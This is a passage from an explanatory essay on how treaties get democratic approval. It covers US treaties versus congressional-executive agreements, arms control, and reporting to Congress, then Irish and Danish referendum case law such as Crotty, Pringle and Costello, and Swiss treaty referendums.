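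He then used survival analysis, a method from medical research in which the agreements take the place of patients. It can handle agreements that were still in force when the data stopped, because it counts them as having lasted at least that long. His main model has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement ends at age t if it has lasted until then. The baseline risk, h₀(t), can rise or fall as agreements get older. The term x stands for features of the agreement, such as its subject, the partner country and whether it is a treaty, and β measures how much each feature matters. If e^β for treaties were 0.5, for instance, a treaty would run half the risk of an otherwise similar executive agreement at every age. (That number is only an illustration.)

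Nyarko found that treaties last significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for subject, partner and other differences. He argues that a treaty takes more political effort, so presidents mostly use one when they intend to keep the promise. Foreign governments can therefore read the choice of a treaty as a sign of commitment, and they would lose that sign if the United States abolished the procedure.

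The result is useful, but it does not show that the Senate's vote makes an agreement last, because presidents may choose treaties for arrangements that would have lasted anyway. An extradition treaty is meant to run indefinitely, while an agreement to reschedule a debt is complete once the debtor has paid. Controlling for subject removes only part of this difference, since two agreements on the same subject can still have very different purposes. Nyarko's own explanation partly supports this objection, because in it the president's commitment comes first and leads to the choice of a treaty. On that account, sending a half-hearted promise to the Senate would not make it last.

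His comparison also does not match the reform that Hathaway proposes. She wants Congress to approve agreements after negotiation, as it did with NAFTA, and says that advance approval is not an adequate substitute for a treaty. By her count, agreements approved after negotiation are rare, so they can be only a small part of the executive agreements in his data. The study is good evidence against treating all executive agreements as equal to treaties, but it provides little evidence about those that both houses have read and approved.

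### Are the routes interchangeable?

Lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether a congressional-executive agreement can replace a treaty. The prevailing view is that it can. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, said in 1987 that such an agreement was an alternative to a treaty "in every instance". In a 1995 article on NAFTA, Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended this view on historical grounds, arguing that presidents, Congress, the courts and scholars had together changed the accepted meaning of the Constitution around the end of the Second World War.

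Laurence Tribe replied that practice cannot change a clause that sets out how to make treaties. If Congress could approve any agreement by ordinary majorities, the framers' two-thirds rule would protect nobody. On this reading, the United States should have joined both the World Trade Organization and NAFTA by treaty. The other side points out that the Constitution does not make the treaty procedure exclusive. John Yoo took a middle position, arguing that agreements on matters Congress can regulate, such as trade, should go through both houses and the rest should be treaties. Hathaway's data fit none of these theories well, because presidents have used both forms for some subjects and only one for others.

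Courts have not settled whether agreements such as NAFTA must be treaties. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been one, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that this was a political question and declined to decide it.

The democratic case for the congressional route is that it includes the House, whose seats follow population much more closely than the Senate's. Modern treaties deal with taxes, education and other matters that the House would normally vote on, and almost no other country leaves one chamber out of approving them. Hathaway also argues that a two-thirds rule gives power to politicians far from the centre. On a standard measure of voting records, the 67th senator from the left in the Congress of 2005 and 2006 was about twice as conservative as the 51st. The filibuster narrows the practical gap between the routes to seven Senate votes, but those are often hard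 to find.

Defenders of the treaty procedure start from federalism. In the 1780s, northern states were willing to give up navigation of the Mississippi for decades to gain trade with Spain. Southern states needed the river and could block the deal because a treaty then required the consent of nine of the thirteen states. The two-thirds rule preserved this protection for regions whose interests the majority might trade away. Hathaway replies that the rule's history is bound up with the interests of slaveholding states and has little relevance now. That is a good reason not to revere the rule, but it does not answer the worry about a regional minority, which could arise again over fishing grounds or a border river.

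Another federal argument concerns the reach of treaties. Many lawyers think a treaty can deal with matters outside the powers that the Constitution gives Congress, while a congressional-executive agreement must stay within the powers of Congress and the president. If so, it makes sense to require more support for treaties in the chamber that represents the states. The argument was stronger before 1913, when state legislatures, not voters, chose senators.

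The argument from durability is that a narrow majority should not be able to make a treaty, because treaties bind people who have not yet voted. The political scientist Robert Dahl saw some merit in this but still preferred the congressional route, because the House had become too important in foreign policy to leave out. Hathaway goes further, arguing that treaties are the less reliable form, partly because presidents can leave them more easily. Other scholars doubt this, since most agreements contain a withdrawal clause whatever their form.

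To assess popular authorization, it is better to compare a treaty with an agreement that Congress approves after negotiation, because in both cases elected members can read the text and refuse it. The congressional route has the stronger claim to represent a majority of the public, while the treaty route gives minorities more protection. Which matters more depends on the agreement. A two-thirds rule is easier to defend when later majorities cannot easily leave the commitment.

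Both refusals are less secure because the president can choose between a treaty and an executive agreement. Political scientists disagree about how much presidents use this choice to avoid defeat. Lawrence Margolis, who studied agreements from 1943 to 1977, found that presidents with little support in the Senate turned to executive agreements. Lisa Martin studied 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999 and found that the choice depended more on the importance of the relationship with the other country than on the number of friendly senators.

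The Senate can insist on a treaty by refusing to consider a bill that approves an agreement, but this requires a majority. If 60 senators are willing to use the ordinary legislative process, the 34 who could have blocked a treaty cannot block the agreement, so their veto is less secure than the constitutional text suggests.

### Arms control

The Senate has defended its role most successfully in arms control. All 15 significant arms control agreements in Hathaway's data for 1980 to 2000 were treaties. The Carter administration considered using an executive agreement for SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union, and the George W. Bush administration at first planned to use one for a nuclear reduction agreement with Russia. Nyarko cites research that found Senate pressure turned both into treaties.

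A statute supports this practice but does not require a treaty. The rule dates from the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 and is now in section 2573 of title 22 of the United States Code. Any action that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" needs either a treaty or a further act of Congress. The president therefore cannot accept a significant limit on American weapons by a sole executive agreement, but can choose whether to seek approval from two thirds of the Senate or from ordinary majorities in both houses.

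President Nixon used both routes for two agreements he signed with the Soviet Union on 26 May 1972. He sent the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles to the Senate. He sent the SALT I interim agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years, to both houses of Congress. They approved it that September by joint resolution, which has the force of law.

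Senator Henry Jackson objected that the freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. At his urging, Congress added to its approval a request that any future treaty not limit American forces to levels below the Soviet ones. The congressional route thus let members put their own terms on record, much as the Senate does when it attaches conditions to a treaty.

SALT I, which was temporary, is the only clear precedent for approving a major arms control agreement through both houses of Congress. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of American foreign relations law, thought this route and the Senate treaty process were generally interchangeable, but warned that a major disarmament agreement might revive old doubts about this. A president who submitted a permanent limit on weapons to both houses would have fairly firm legal ground under the statute, but would probably still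 face a fight with the Senate.

The statute also has a gap, because it applies to actions that "obligate" the United States, and a political commitment creates no legal obligation. A president who made a nonbinding promise to limit weapons could argue that he needed neither kind of approval.

### What Congress is told afterwards

Congress cannot object to an agreement it does not know about. In 1969 the Senate set up a subcommittee to look into American military commitments abroad, which discovered that presidents had made agreements on bases and military aid without telling Congress. Congress responded by passing the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send it the text of every binding international agreement, other than treaties, within 60 days after the agreement took effect.

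The department often reported agreements late. Congress twice cut off money for carrying out unreported agreements, in the late 1980s and again from 2005 to 2007, but released the money as soon as the department sent the text. Presidents could also avoid the law by making political commitments, which it did not cover.

Congress closed part of that gap in an amendment that took effect in September 2023. The department must now report significant political commitments too. Its monthly reports must cover each agreement or commitment after it is signed and again after it takes effect, and explain the legal authority for it. The department must also publish most texts within 120 days after they take effect. Reporting after signing is an improvement because Congress may learn of an agreement while it can still try to stop it.

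The amendment has a large exception for political commitments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, cites three law professors who sued for records and learned that the Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements.

The first audit under the new rules appeared in June 2026. GAO found that the State Department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and commitments (29 percent) late. The late ones were an average of 2.3 monthly reports behind. Congress did not hear about one agreement, concluded on 4 November 2024, until the end of March 2025. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time, and it spread the texts and legal explanations over four web pages that could not be searched together.

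The department had not asked other agencies what legal authority they were relying on for political commitments. It gave Congress the same general statement about the president's constitutional powers for every such commitment. The amendment was supposed to produce a specific explanation in each case, so using one general statement defeats much of its purpose.

The delays seem to have had administrative causes. Agencies sent documents in late, translations took time, and the department did not track who had missed the deadline. The audit may understate the problem, because the 311 agreements it covers include only unclassified ones that the department eventually reported.

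Hollis, who used to work in the State Department's treaty office, writes that reporting has worsened since the audit period ended in March 2025. He points to a lawsuit by the legal publication Lawfare over agreements on deportation, trade and defence that the Trump administration has not published or explained. The department has accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations. It rejected one that would have other agencies regularly confirm that they had reported everything, and another for written procedures to meet the publication deadline.

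In May 2026, two members introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) to widen the range of documents the department must send. The Cato Institute argues that reporting is a poor substitute for consent and that Congress should use its control over money. Under its proposal, any agreement the executive branch reported late would automatically lose funding until Congress voted to restore it.

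## Ireland and Denmark: referendums when a treaty transfers power

An American president can usually choose how to get an agreement approved, but Irish and Danish governments have less choice. An Irish government must hold a referendum before a treaty gives an international body powers that the constitution assigns to national institutions. A Danish government must do the same unless five sixths of the members of parliament approve the transfer. Since 1972 Ireland has held nine referendums on European treaties, and Denmark has held nine on European treaties and its own exemptions from them.

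Neither constitution lists the treaties that voters must approve, so someone has to decide whether a treaty transfers power. Private citizens in both countries have sued their governments over such decisions.

### Ireland: no change to the constitution without a vote

Most treaties never reach Irish voters. The government negotiates them and lays them before the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. It needs the Dáil's approval for a treaty that costs public money, unless the treaty is technical or administrative. Like Britain, Ireland is dualist.

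An amendment to Ireland's constitution must pass both houses of parliament and then win a majority of the votes cast in a referendum, with no minimum turnout. Cahill, in *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*, counts 41 such referendums between 1937 and 2023, on a wide range of subjects. If a treaty would require Ireland to do something that the constitution forbids, the government needs voters to approve an amendment before it can ratify the treaty.

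Membership of the European Communities, which later became the EU, clearly conflicted with the Irish constitution. Community institutions could make laws and deliver judgments that were binding in Ireland, but the constitution reserved lawmaking for the Irish parliament and judging for the Irish courts. In May 1972 voters approved an amendment that allowed the state to join three named communities and protected anything "necessitated" by membership from constitutional challenge. It left open whether voters would have to approve later changes to the treaties.

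### Crotty: what the voters of 1972 had agreed to

In 1986 the member states made their first major revision of the founding treaties, the Single European Act. Title II amended those treaties, mainly to complete the common market, and Title III committed the twelve governments to cooperate on foreign policy. The Irish government meant to ratify the whole Act without a referendum. Raymond Crotty, an economist who opposed Irish membership, went to court to stop it and won a temporary injunction on Christmas Eve.

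In *Crotty v An Taoiseach* (the Taoiseach is the prime minister), the Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) ruled separately on the two parts. It accepted that Crotty could sue, even though the treaty threatened him no more than anyone else, because the treaty would affect every citizen.

On Title II, Crotty argued that voters had agreed in 1972 to the Communities as they then stood, so any later change needed a new vote. The government answered that voters had agreed to join "dynamic and developing entities" and had accepted in advance any changes within the original aims. The court held that the 1972 amendment covered treaty changes that "do not alter the essential scope or objectives of the Communities". This was close to the government's position, but the court refused to treat the 1972 vote as open-ended authority.

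Title II passed the test, although in six cases it replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting, so Ireland could be outvoted where it had previously held a veto. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the largest of the Communities in 1957, had already provided for many decisions to move from unanimity to majority voting after a transitional period, so voters in 1972 were joining an organization that was already set to change in this way. The court also found that the new provisions on research and the environment fell within the original aims, and that a new lower court attached to the European Court of Justice would take no significant further judicial power from Ireland. However, it warned that governments could not assume they could give up every remaining veto without a referendum.

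The court gave only one judgment on Title II because the constitution at the time required a single judgment on whether a statute was valid. It also barred judges from disclosing any dissent, so the judgment does not show whether they all agreed.

### Crotty: the government's freedom in foreign policy

The judges were allowed to disagree publicly about Title III, and they split three to two. The court held that Ireland could not ratify this part without a referendum. The government could not rely on the 1972 amendment, because foreign-policy cooperation lay outside the treaties that voters had approved.

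Brian Walsh, for the majority, reasoned that the constitution leaves the government free to decide each question of foreign policy as it arises, subject to the Dáil and ultimately the voters, but does not let it give up that freedom. Title III would oblige Ireland to consult its partners before settling its position, take full account of their views and avoid obstructing a consensus as far as possible. Walsh concluded that these obligations would materially limit Ireland's right to say yes or no, which the court regarded as the essence of sovereignty, so only the people could authorize them.

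Séamus Henchy added that the constitution makes the common good of the Irish people the standard for Irish foreign policy, whereas Title III would require ministers to measure their decisions against a position shared by twelve states. The government had argued that the treaty did little more than write down existing practice. Henchy thought this underestimated the treaty, because governments cannot drop a treaty obligation whenever they like, as they can a habit of consulting each other.

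Chief Justice Thomas Finlay, dissenting, read the same clauses as duties to listen and consult. No other state could override an Irish decision, and he saw nothing in the constitution that required an amendment each time Ireland promised to consult its partners. He also thought the constitution gave control of treaties mainly to the Dáil. In his view, courts should step in to protect an individual's rights or if the government clearly disregarded the constitution, and Crotty had shown neither. Frank Griffin agreed, pointing to the careful drafting (governments would "endeavour" to do most of these things) and noting that the cooperation had been going on since 1970.

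The dissenters seem to have the better reading of Title III, which left every final decision with Ireland. The majority's principle is also hard to confine, since almost any treaty limits what a government may do later. But Walsh was surely right about timing. Ireland would still be bound by a treaty it had ratified without a referendum, so a court that waits until the treaty is in force acts too late to give voters an effective choice. Irish courts are willing to stop ratification, and any citizen can ask them to, so an Irish government cannot easily evade the referendum requirement.

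Ireland could give up six vetoes without a referendum because voters had already authorized the Communities to make economic law. It needed a referendum to promise consultation on foreign policy because nobody had asked voters about a common foreign policy. Whether an earlier vote covered a change mattered more than the size of the change.

Henchy also saw no constitutional objection to a non-binding arrangement for consulting other states. In an earlier case, the court had refused to interfere with a British-Irish communiqué on Northern Ireland because it was a statement of policy, not a treaty. An Irish government, like an American president, can therefore avoid a vote by making a political commitment, if its partners will accept one.

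### Votes held to be safe

Irish voters approved the Single European Act in May 1987. Governments then called referendums on the Maastricht, Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon treaties, and in 2012 on the Fiscal Compact, a treaty on budget discipline. No court had ordered any of these votes, and the constitution probably did not require all of them.

The "essential scope or objectives" test is vague, and an Irish government has no good way of finding out in advance how it applies. Doyle (2023), in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, explains that the president can refer a bill to the Supreme Court before signing it, but that no such procedure exists for treaties. The courts consider the question only if somebody sues. Holding a referendum at the start is usually safer, because a government that skips it and then loses in court will have to hold one anyway, months late, against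 opponents who can say that it tried to avoid the voters.

For popular authorization, holding an unnecessary referendum is a minor fault. Still, the practice means that treaties are put to voters according to legal risk, which has little to do with which treaties they would most want to vote on. The Unified Patent Court, an international court that decides disputes over European patents, is an example. The Irish government accepts that Ireland cannot join without a referendum, because the court would take over cases that the constitution leaves to Irish judges. The government planned the vote for June 2024, alongside local and European elections, but in April it postponed the vote, saying that the public needed more time to discuss the subject, and set no new date. The court had opened without Ireland in June 2023.

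### Pringle: a rescue fund without a referendum

In 2012 the euro-area countries were setting up the European Stability Mechanism, a permanent fund to lend to member governments that could no longer borrow at affordable interest rates. Ireland's share of its capital was about €11 billion, most of it payable only if the fund called for it. The government proposed to ratify the treaty with parliament's approval alone, but Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Dáil, argued that the Crotty judgment required a referendum.

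In *Pringle v Government of Ireland and Others* (Denham, Hardiman and colleagues, 2012), the Supreme Court rejected Pringle's challenge by six votes to one. Chief Justice Susan Denham accepted that a government may not hand over control of policy, but found that this treaty did not do so. In her view, the government was exercising its power to make policy when it joined the fund. Ireland could be outvoted on some of the fund's later decisions, but she held that those decisions only carried out the policy it had already agreed to.

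Doyle adds that the majority also gave a broader reason, which is that the constitution provides for Ireland to make treaties, and every treaty restricts what the state can do afterwards. If every restriction needed a referendum, the government's power to make treaties would be close to useless. On this reading, Crotty prevents a government from transferring the power to make policy to an international organization, but not from accepting ordinary obligations.

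This is a sensible revision of Crotty, but Title III might not fail the revised test, since Ireland kept the power to decide its own foreign policy. Adrian Hardiman, the only dissenter, thought there should have been a referendum and that his colleagues risked making Crotty meaningless. It is also hard to separate making policy from carrying it out when the decision is whether to lend a government tens of billions of euros.

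Two months before the court announced its decision, Irish voters had approved the Fiscal Compact, which mostly tightened budget rules that Ireland already had to follow. A country had to ratify the compact to borrow from the rescue fund. Although the two were linked, voters decided only on the compact. Parliament alone approved the fund, which put billions of euros of public money at risk.

### Costello: the Canada trade agreement in Ireland

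CETA's investor tribunals, over which Wallonia held up the agreement in 2016, also met opposition in Ireland. A Canadian investor who believes an Irish measure has breached the agreement can take a claim to a tribunal without first going to an Irish court. Patrick Costello, a member of the Dáil for the Green Party, which was then in government, sued to stop the government from ratifying CETA.

The Supreme Court ruled for him in November 2022 by four votes to three. Under the Irish constitution, courts established by law administer justice, and the Supreme Court's decisions are final. The majority was concerned that CETA's tribunals could decide disputes that would otherwise go to Irish judges, or could reach a result that conflicted with a Supreme Court decision. Other treaties to which Ireland belongs, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, also have tribunals that can disagree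 with Irish courts. CETA differed because the Arbitration Act 2010 would make its tribunals' awards almost automatically enforceable in Ireland. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Supreme Court Blocks Ireland Ratifying CETA* (2023), the decisive point in Elizabeth Dunne's lead judgment was that this enforcement would bring an international award back into the domestic legal system.

The court stopped CETA because of how Irish judges would enforce its tribunals' awards. A majority rejected the complaint that had worried the Walloons most, that governments would abandon good laws for fear of having to compensate foreign companies. The majority reasoned that parliament would remain legally free to pass any law it liked. A majority also did not object to a joint committee of EU and Canadian officials that can issue interpretations binding on the tribunals.

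Chief Justice Donal O'Donnell, in the minority, thought enforceability was irrelevant because the tribunals apply international law and do not affect Irish courts' authority over Irish law. His test was whether CETA would in practice seriously restrict the work of parliament, government and courts, and he concluded from how the tribunals would operate that it would not. Doyle finds this approach more convincing than the majority's, and it at least addresses what people were arguing about. But it would require judges to predict the behaviour of tribunals that do not yet exist.

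The court also suggested a way to avoid a referendum. In *Costello -v- The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, Hogan (2022) proposed that parliament could amend the Arbitration Act to let the High Court refuse to enforce an award that seriously compromised Ireland's constitutional identity, the fundamental principles of its constitutional order or its obligations under EU law. Six of the seven judges agreed that this would remove the problem, including the three who thought there was no problem even without the amendment. Only Peter Charleton held that the amendment would not be enough and would breach CETA.

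Doyle argues that the solution undermines the ruling. Charleton objected to enforcement itself, while the other three judges in the majority objected only to the risk of enforcing an unacceptable award. No single ground for blocking CETA therefore had the support of four judges. The amendment may also break another treaty. Under the Washington Convention on investment disputes, states must enforce awards of money as if they were final judgments of their own courts, and scholars disagree about whether a country may add exceptions.

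The government took the route the judges had offered and published a bill in December 2025, which the president signed on 17 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Arbitration (Amendment) Act 2026 Signed Into Law*, an investor needs the High Court's permission to enforce an award, and no award is enforceable if enforcing it would compromise Ireland's constitutional order or the autonomy of EU law. The foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said in EIN Presswire's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026) that she now intended to go ahead with ratification.

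Two days after the signing, Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the opposition party Sinn Féin, asked the High Court to block it. The government undertook to give a day's notice before ratifying (The Irish Times, *Sinn Féin MEP Lynn Boylan’s Canada-EU trade deal challenge to be heard*, 2026). Three judges began hearing the case on 27 October 2026 (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP’s challenge to EU-Canada free trade*, 2026).

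If the Act survives, Ireland will be able to ratify CETA without holding a referendum or changing the agreement. Doyle had expected the government to try hard to avoid a popular vote, since it is difficult to win public support for investor tribunals. Avoiding the vote this way is not improper, because a referendum is necessary only if a treaty conflicts with the constitution, and parliament may remove the conflict through legislation. Elected representatives also had a real decision to make, since members of the Dáil and the Senate could have refused to pass the Act. But the case shows that an Irish government can sometimes avoid a referendum on a treaty by changing related domestic law.

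The delay has also had limited effect, because most of the changes CETA was likely to bring for Irish businesses and shoppers were in place before the Supreme Court heard the case. The EU has provisionally applied the trade parts of the agreement since 2017, abolishing almost all tariffs on trade with Canada. By the Irish government's figures, Ireland's trade in goods and services with Canada grew from €3.2 billion in 2016 to more than €12 billion in 2024.

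### Denmark: five sixths of parliament or the voters

The Supreme Court of Denmark (2013) describes three levels of approval for treaties in its judgment on the Lisbon Treaty. Most treaties need only a simple majority in the Folketing, the Danish parliament. A treaty that transfers powers from Danish authorities must go through the special procedure in Section 20 of the constitution. A transfer too large or too vague for Section 20 would require a constitutional amendment.

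Section 20 of Denmark's constitution dates from 1953, when the country wanted to join international organizations without amending the constitution each time. A bill under this section needs the votes of five sixths of the Folketing's 179 members, or 150, so absent members in effect count against it. If the bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can drop it or put it to a referendum.

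Thirty members who withhold their votes can therefore force a referendum on a treaty, but they cannot block it as a minority in the US Senate can. The commission that prepared the Danish constitution wanted a majority of the population to support any surrender of powers, and it presumably saw a near-unanimous vote in parliament as good evidence of that support.

A large parliamentary majority is not always good evidence of popular support. In May 1992 the Folketing approved the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, by 130 votes to 25. That was about five sixths of the members who voted, but 20 short of the 150 votes Section 20 required. The treaty went to a referendum three weeks later, and voters narrowly rejected it. If Section 20 had counted only the members present, as the American rule does, Denmark might well have joined without anyone discovering that most voters were opposed.

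### When a Danish No counts

Under section 42 of the Danish constitution, a referendum rejects a bill only if a majority of those who vote oppose it and those opponents make up at least 30 percent of everyone entitled to vote.

How hard this is depends on turnout. If half the electorate votes, the share of the votes that No needs is:

30 percent ÷ 50 percent = 60 percent

With 58 percent of the votes, the No side would have only 29 percent of the electorate, and the treaty would go through although most of those who voted had opposed it. At 40 percent turnout No would need 75 percent of the votes, and below 30 percent turnout it could not win at all. Once turnout passes 60 percent, the extra condition makes no difference, because any majority of the votes is also more than 30 percent of the electorate. (These figures leave out blank and invalid ballots.)

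The rule stops a small but motivated group from defeating a treaty that parliament supports when other voters stay at home. It also in effect counts abstainers on the government's side, though people may abstain for many reasons. The rule has not mattered in practice so far, because turnout was high enough that more than 35 percent of the electorate voted No in each of Denmark's three rejections.

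### The Maastricht judgment of 1998

Danish voters approved the Maastricht Treaty in a second referendum in 1993, after Denmark had obtained opt-outs. A group of citizens then argued in court that the treaty transferred more power than Section 20 of the constitution allows, so Denmark should have amended the constitution.

How much power Denmark may transfer depends largely on a phrase in Section 20 of its constitution. In one common English version, Denmark may transfer powers "to such extent as shall be provided by statute", which suggests that the Folketing can transfer as much as it likes. The translation of the 2013 judgment has "to a certain specified extent", and the Supreme Court had interpreted the phrase in that stricter sense in 1998. The law approving a transfer must state which subjects it covers and what kind of power the organization receives, so that one can judge how much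 sovereignty Denmark is giving up.

The court allowed the law to describe subjects in broad categories, leave room for interpretation and refer to the treaty for the details, and on this basis it upheld the transfer. A "flexibility clause" let the Communities act, with the unanimous agreement of the member states, where the treaty gave them no specific power. The judges read the clause as confined to the fields the treaty already covered, and held that the Danish government must veto proposals that went beyond those fields.

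The citizens had also objected that the European Court of Justice, which interprets the treaties, could gradually enlarge the powers Denmark had transferred. The Supreme Court accepted that European judges may develop the law within the treaty. But it held that if a European rule clearly went beyond the transferred powers, Danish courts would have to declare it inapplicable in Denmark, even if the European Court of Justice had upheld it. The Supreme Court described such a situation as extraordinary, but in the 2016 Ajos case it refused to apply an EU principle.

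The Danish court's standard is loose, but it helps answer what an approval covers, because the court treats the original approval as having a limit that courts can enforce decades later. The Irish provision on acts "necessitated" by membership protects EU law from challenge much more broadly.

### Why the patent court went to a vote and Lisbon did not

The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 gave the European Parliament a share in much more legislation and replaced unanimity with majority voting in many areas. It also created a permanent president of the European Council, the body in which national leaders meet. In 2008 the Danish government had the Folketing approve Lisbon as an ordinary treaty, without using Section 20. Thirty citizens sued, and in 2011 the Supreme Court let their case go ahead because the treaty affected lawmaking in important areas of life for the whole population.

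The citizens lost in February 2013. Their case was about the lower limit of Section 20, the point at which the special procedure becomes necessary, whereas the Maastricht case had been about the upper limit. They argued that a transfer means something different once Denmark loses its veto over how others use the power. When an organization makes rules by unanimity, Denmark can block any rule it dislikes, but under majority voting it can be outvoted.

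The Supreme Court of Denmark observed that a series of treaties had gradually weakened each member state's ability to affect EU legislation. But it held that the relevant questions under Section 20 are which powers Denmark has transferred and to whom. Changes to how the organization votes or divides work between its institutions matter only if they go so far that it becomes in effect a different organization. The EU had not become a different organization, because it was still an association of independent states and exercised powers that they had given it.

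The citizens also claimed that Lisbon gave the EU some entirely new powers. The court did not overturn the government's assessment that the treaty gave it none, and added that this assessment binds the Danish authorities. If the EU later adopts a measure that goes beyond this assessment and affects people in Denmark, they can challenge it.

This is a reasonable reading of the text but a less satisfying account of what a people agrees to, because whether Denmark can refuse is surely part of what it means to hand over a power. The Irish court had taken this point more seriously in Crotty when it warned that some vetoes might be too important to give up without a vote.

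The Danish challenge also came late. Crotty stopped the Irish government before it ratified, but the Lisbon Treaty had been in force for more than three years when the Danish court ruled. The Danish government had asked that any judgment against it take effect only after it had a chance to follow Section 20, and the citizens accepted this. A victory for them might therefore have led to a referendum on a treaty that already bound Denmark internationally.

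The next Danish referendum, in May 2014, was on joining the Unified Patent Court. The court's judgments apply directly to companies and inventors in Denmark, in cases that Danish courts used to decide. Joining therefore meant transferring judicial power, so Section 20 applied. The Danish People's Party and the left-wing Red-Green Alliance, which both opposed joining, had won 34 of the Folketing's 179 seats at the previous election. That left the other parties five short of the 150 votes needed to approve the court without a referendum, so the question went to the voters.

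### The votes since 1972

The table gives the Yes share of valid votes. The Danish referendum of 1986 was advisory. The government called it because most members of the Folketing opposed the Single European Act. The Danish votes of 2000, 2015 and 2022 concerned opt-outs from the Maastricht Treaty.

| Country | Date | Subject | Yes (%) | Result | Turnout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 10 May 1972 | Joining the European Communities | 83.1 | Yes | 70.9 |
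| Ireland | 26 May 1987 | Single European Act | 69.9 | Yes | 44.1 |
| Ireland | 18 June 1992 | Maastricht Treaty | 69.1 | Yes | 57.3 |
| Ireland | 22 May 1998 | Amsterdam Treaty | 61.7 | Yes | 56.2 |
| Ireland | 7 June 2001 | Nice Treaty | 46.1 | No | 34.8 |
| Ireland | 19 October 2002 | Nice Treaty, second vote | 62.9 | Yes | 49.5 |
| Ireland | 12 June 2008 | Lisbon Treaty | 46.6 | No | 53.1 |
| Ireland | 2 October 2009 | Lisbon Treaty, second vote | 67.1 | Yes | 59.0 |
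| Ireland | 31 May 2012 | Fiscal Compact | 60.3 | Yes | 50.6 |
| Denmark | 2 October 1972 | Joining the European Communities | 63.3 | Yes | 90.1 |
| Denmark | 27 February 1986 | Single European Act (advisory) | 56.2 | Yes | 75.4 |
| Denmark | 2 June 1992 | Maastricht Treaty | 49.3 | No | 83.1 |
| Denmark | 18 May 1993 | Maastricht Treaty with opt-outs | 56.7 | Yes | 86.5 |
| Denmark | 28 May 1998 | Amsterdam Treaty | 55.1 | Yes | 76.2 |
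| Denmark | 28 September 2000 | Joining the euro | 46.8 | No | 87.6 |
| Denmark | 25 May 2014 | Unified Patent Court | 62.5 | Yes | 55.9 |
| Denmark | 3 December 2015 | Replacing the justice and home affairs opt-out | 46.9 | No | 72.0 |
| Denmark | 1 June 2022 | Ending the defence opt-out | 66.9 | Yes | 65.8 |

Under the Danish rule, the Nice and Lisbon treaties would both have passed in Ireland at the first attempt. Those who voted against the Nice Treaty in 2001 made up less than a fifth of the electorate, and those who voted against the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 made up about 28 percent. This comparison assumes that the same people would have voted under either rule, which is uncertain, because Irish opponents of a treaty would have had more reason to persuade their supporters to vote under the Danish rule.

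### What makes a referendum necessary

If a treaty requires a change to the Irish constitution, Ireland must hold a referendum even if every member of parliament supports the treaty, because only the people can amend the constitution. In Denmark, agreement among the parties can make a referendum unnecessary, so the same treaty may go to a referendum under one Folketing but not under the next.

Danish parties had also promised to consult the voters before giving up any of the opt-outs, so a referendum on defence was politically hard to avoid in 2022, whatever Section 20 required.

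Both constitutions make the transfer of legal power the test. A good argument for this is that approving a treaty covers its fixed obligations better than it covers the later decisions of an international body, so there is more reason to ask the public directly before handing over power. Judges can also apply this test, because they can determine whether a foreign court's rulings will bind Danish companies. A rule requiring referendums on "important" treaties would give them little guidance.

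The drawback of tying referendums to transfers of power is that a treaty's effect on people's lives has almost no influence on whether they get to vote on it. Danes voted on a patent court but not on the Lisbon Treaty, and the Irish voted on the Fiscal Compact but not on the eurozone rescue fund. Both countries ratified the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2016 without a referendum, although cutting emissions affects how people travel, farm and heat their homes. The agreement gives no international body the power to make law in Ireland or Denmark. In both countries, a treaty can impose heavy obligations without a referendum if national authorities remain responsible for carrying them out.

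## Switzerland: treaty referendums and the majority of cantons

Swiss voters can demand a referendum on a treaty even if it transfers no power to an international body, but they seldom do. The Swiss argue more about which majority a treaty needs, because a few treaties require a majority of the 26 cantons, the federation's member states, as well as a majority of voters. As of December 2026, parliament is deciding whether a package of agreements with the EU needs both majorities.

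### Articles 140 and 141

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, negotiates and signs treaties. All but minor treaties then need the approval of both chambers of parliament. Seats in the National Council are divided among the cantons by population. In the Council of States, each canton has two members, except for six that count as half-cantons for historical reasons and have one each.

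Article 140 of the Swiss constitution (1999) requires a mandatory referendum on joining an organization for collective security or a supranational community. The United Nations counts as a collective security organization, and the EU would count as a supranational community because its law directly binds people in its member states. A mandatory referendum needs a double majority, meaning a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons. The majority of voters in each canton decides that canton's vote, which counts as one, or as half for a half-canton. There are 23 cantonal votes, so a treaty needs at least 12.

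Article 141 is much broader. It covers treaties of unlimited duration that cannot be terminated, treaties for joining an international organization, and treaties that contain important legislative provisions or need a federal statute to carry them out. These treaties go to a vote only if 50,000 voters (roughly one in a hundred) or eight cantons request it within 100 days of official publication. A majority of the votes cast is then enough, whatever the turnout.

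Before 1920, the Swiss government and parliament had never given the people the last word on an important matter of foreign policy, according to a brochure by the Swiss Parliament. That year they put membership of the League of Nations to a referendum that required a majority of both voters and cantons, although the constitution did not require such a vote. From 1921, the constitution let voters demand a referendum on treaties that had no withdrawal clause or ran for more than 15 years.

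The 1921 test was weak because even a very important treaty could fall outside it if it contained a withdrawal clause. The legal scholars Kunz and Peters report that only about 5 percent of treaties came under the rule, and that voters requested a referendum only three times. Switzerland joined the Council of Europe in 1963 and the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974 without giving voters a right to a referendum on either.

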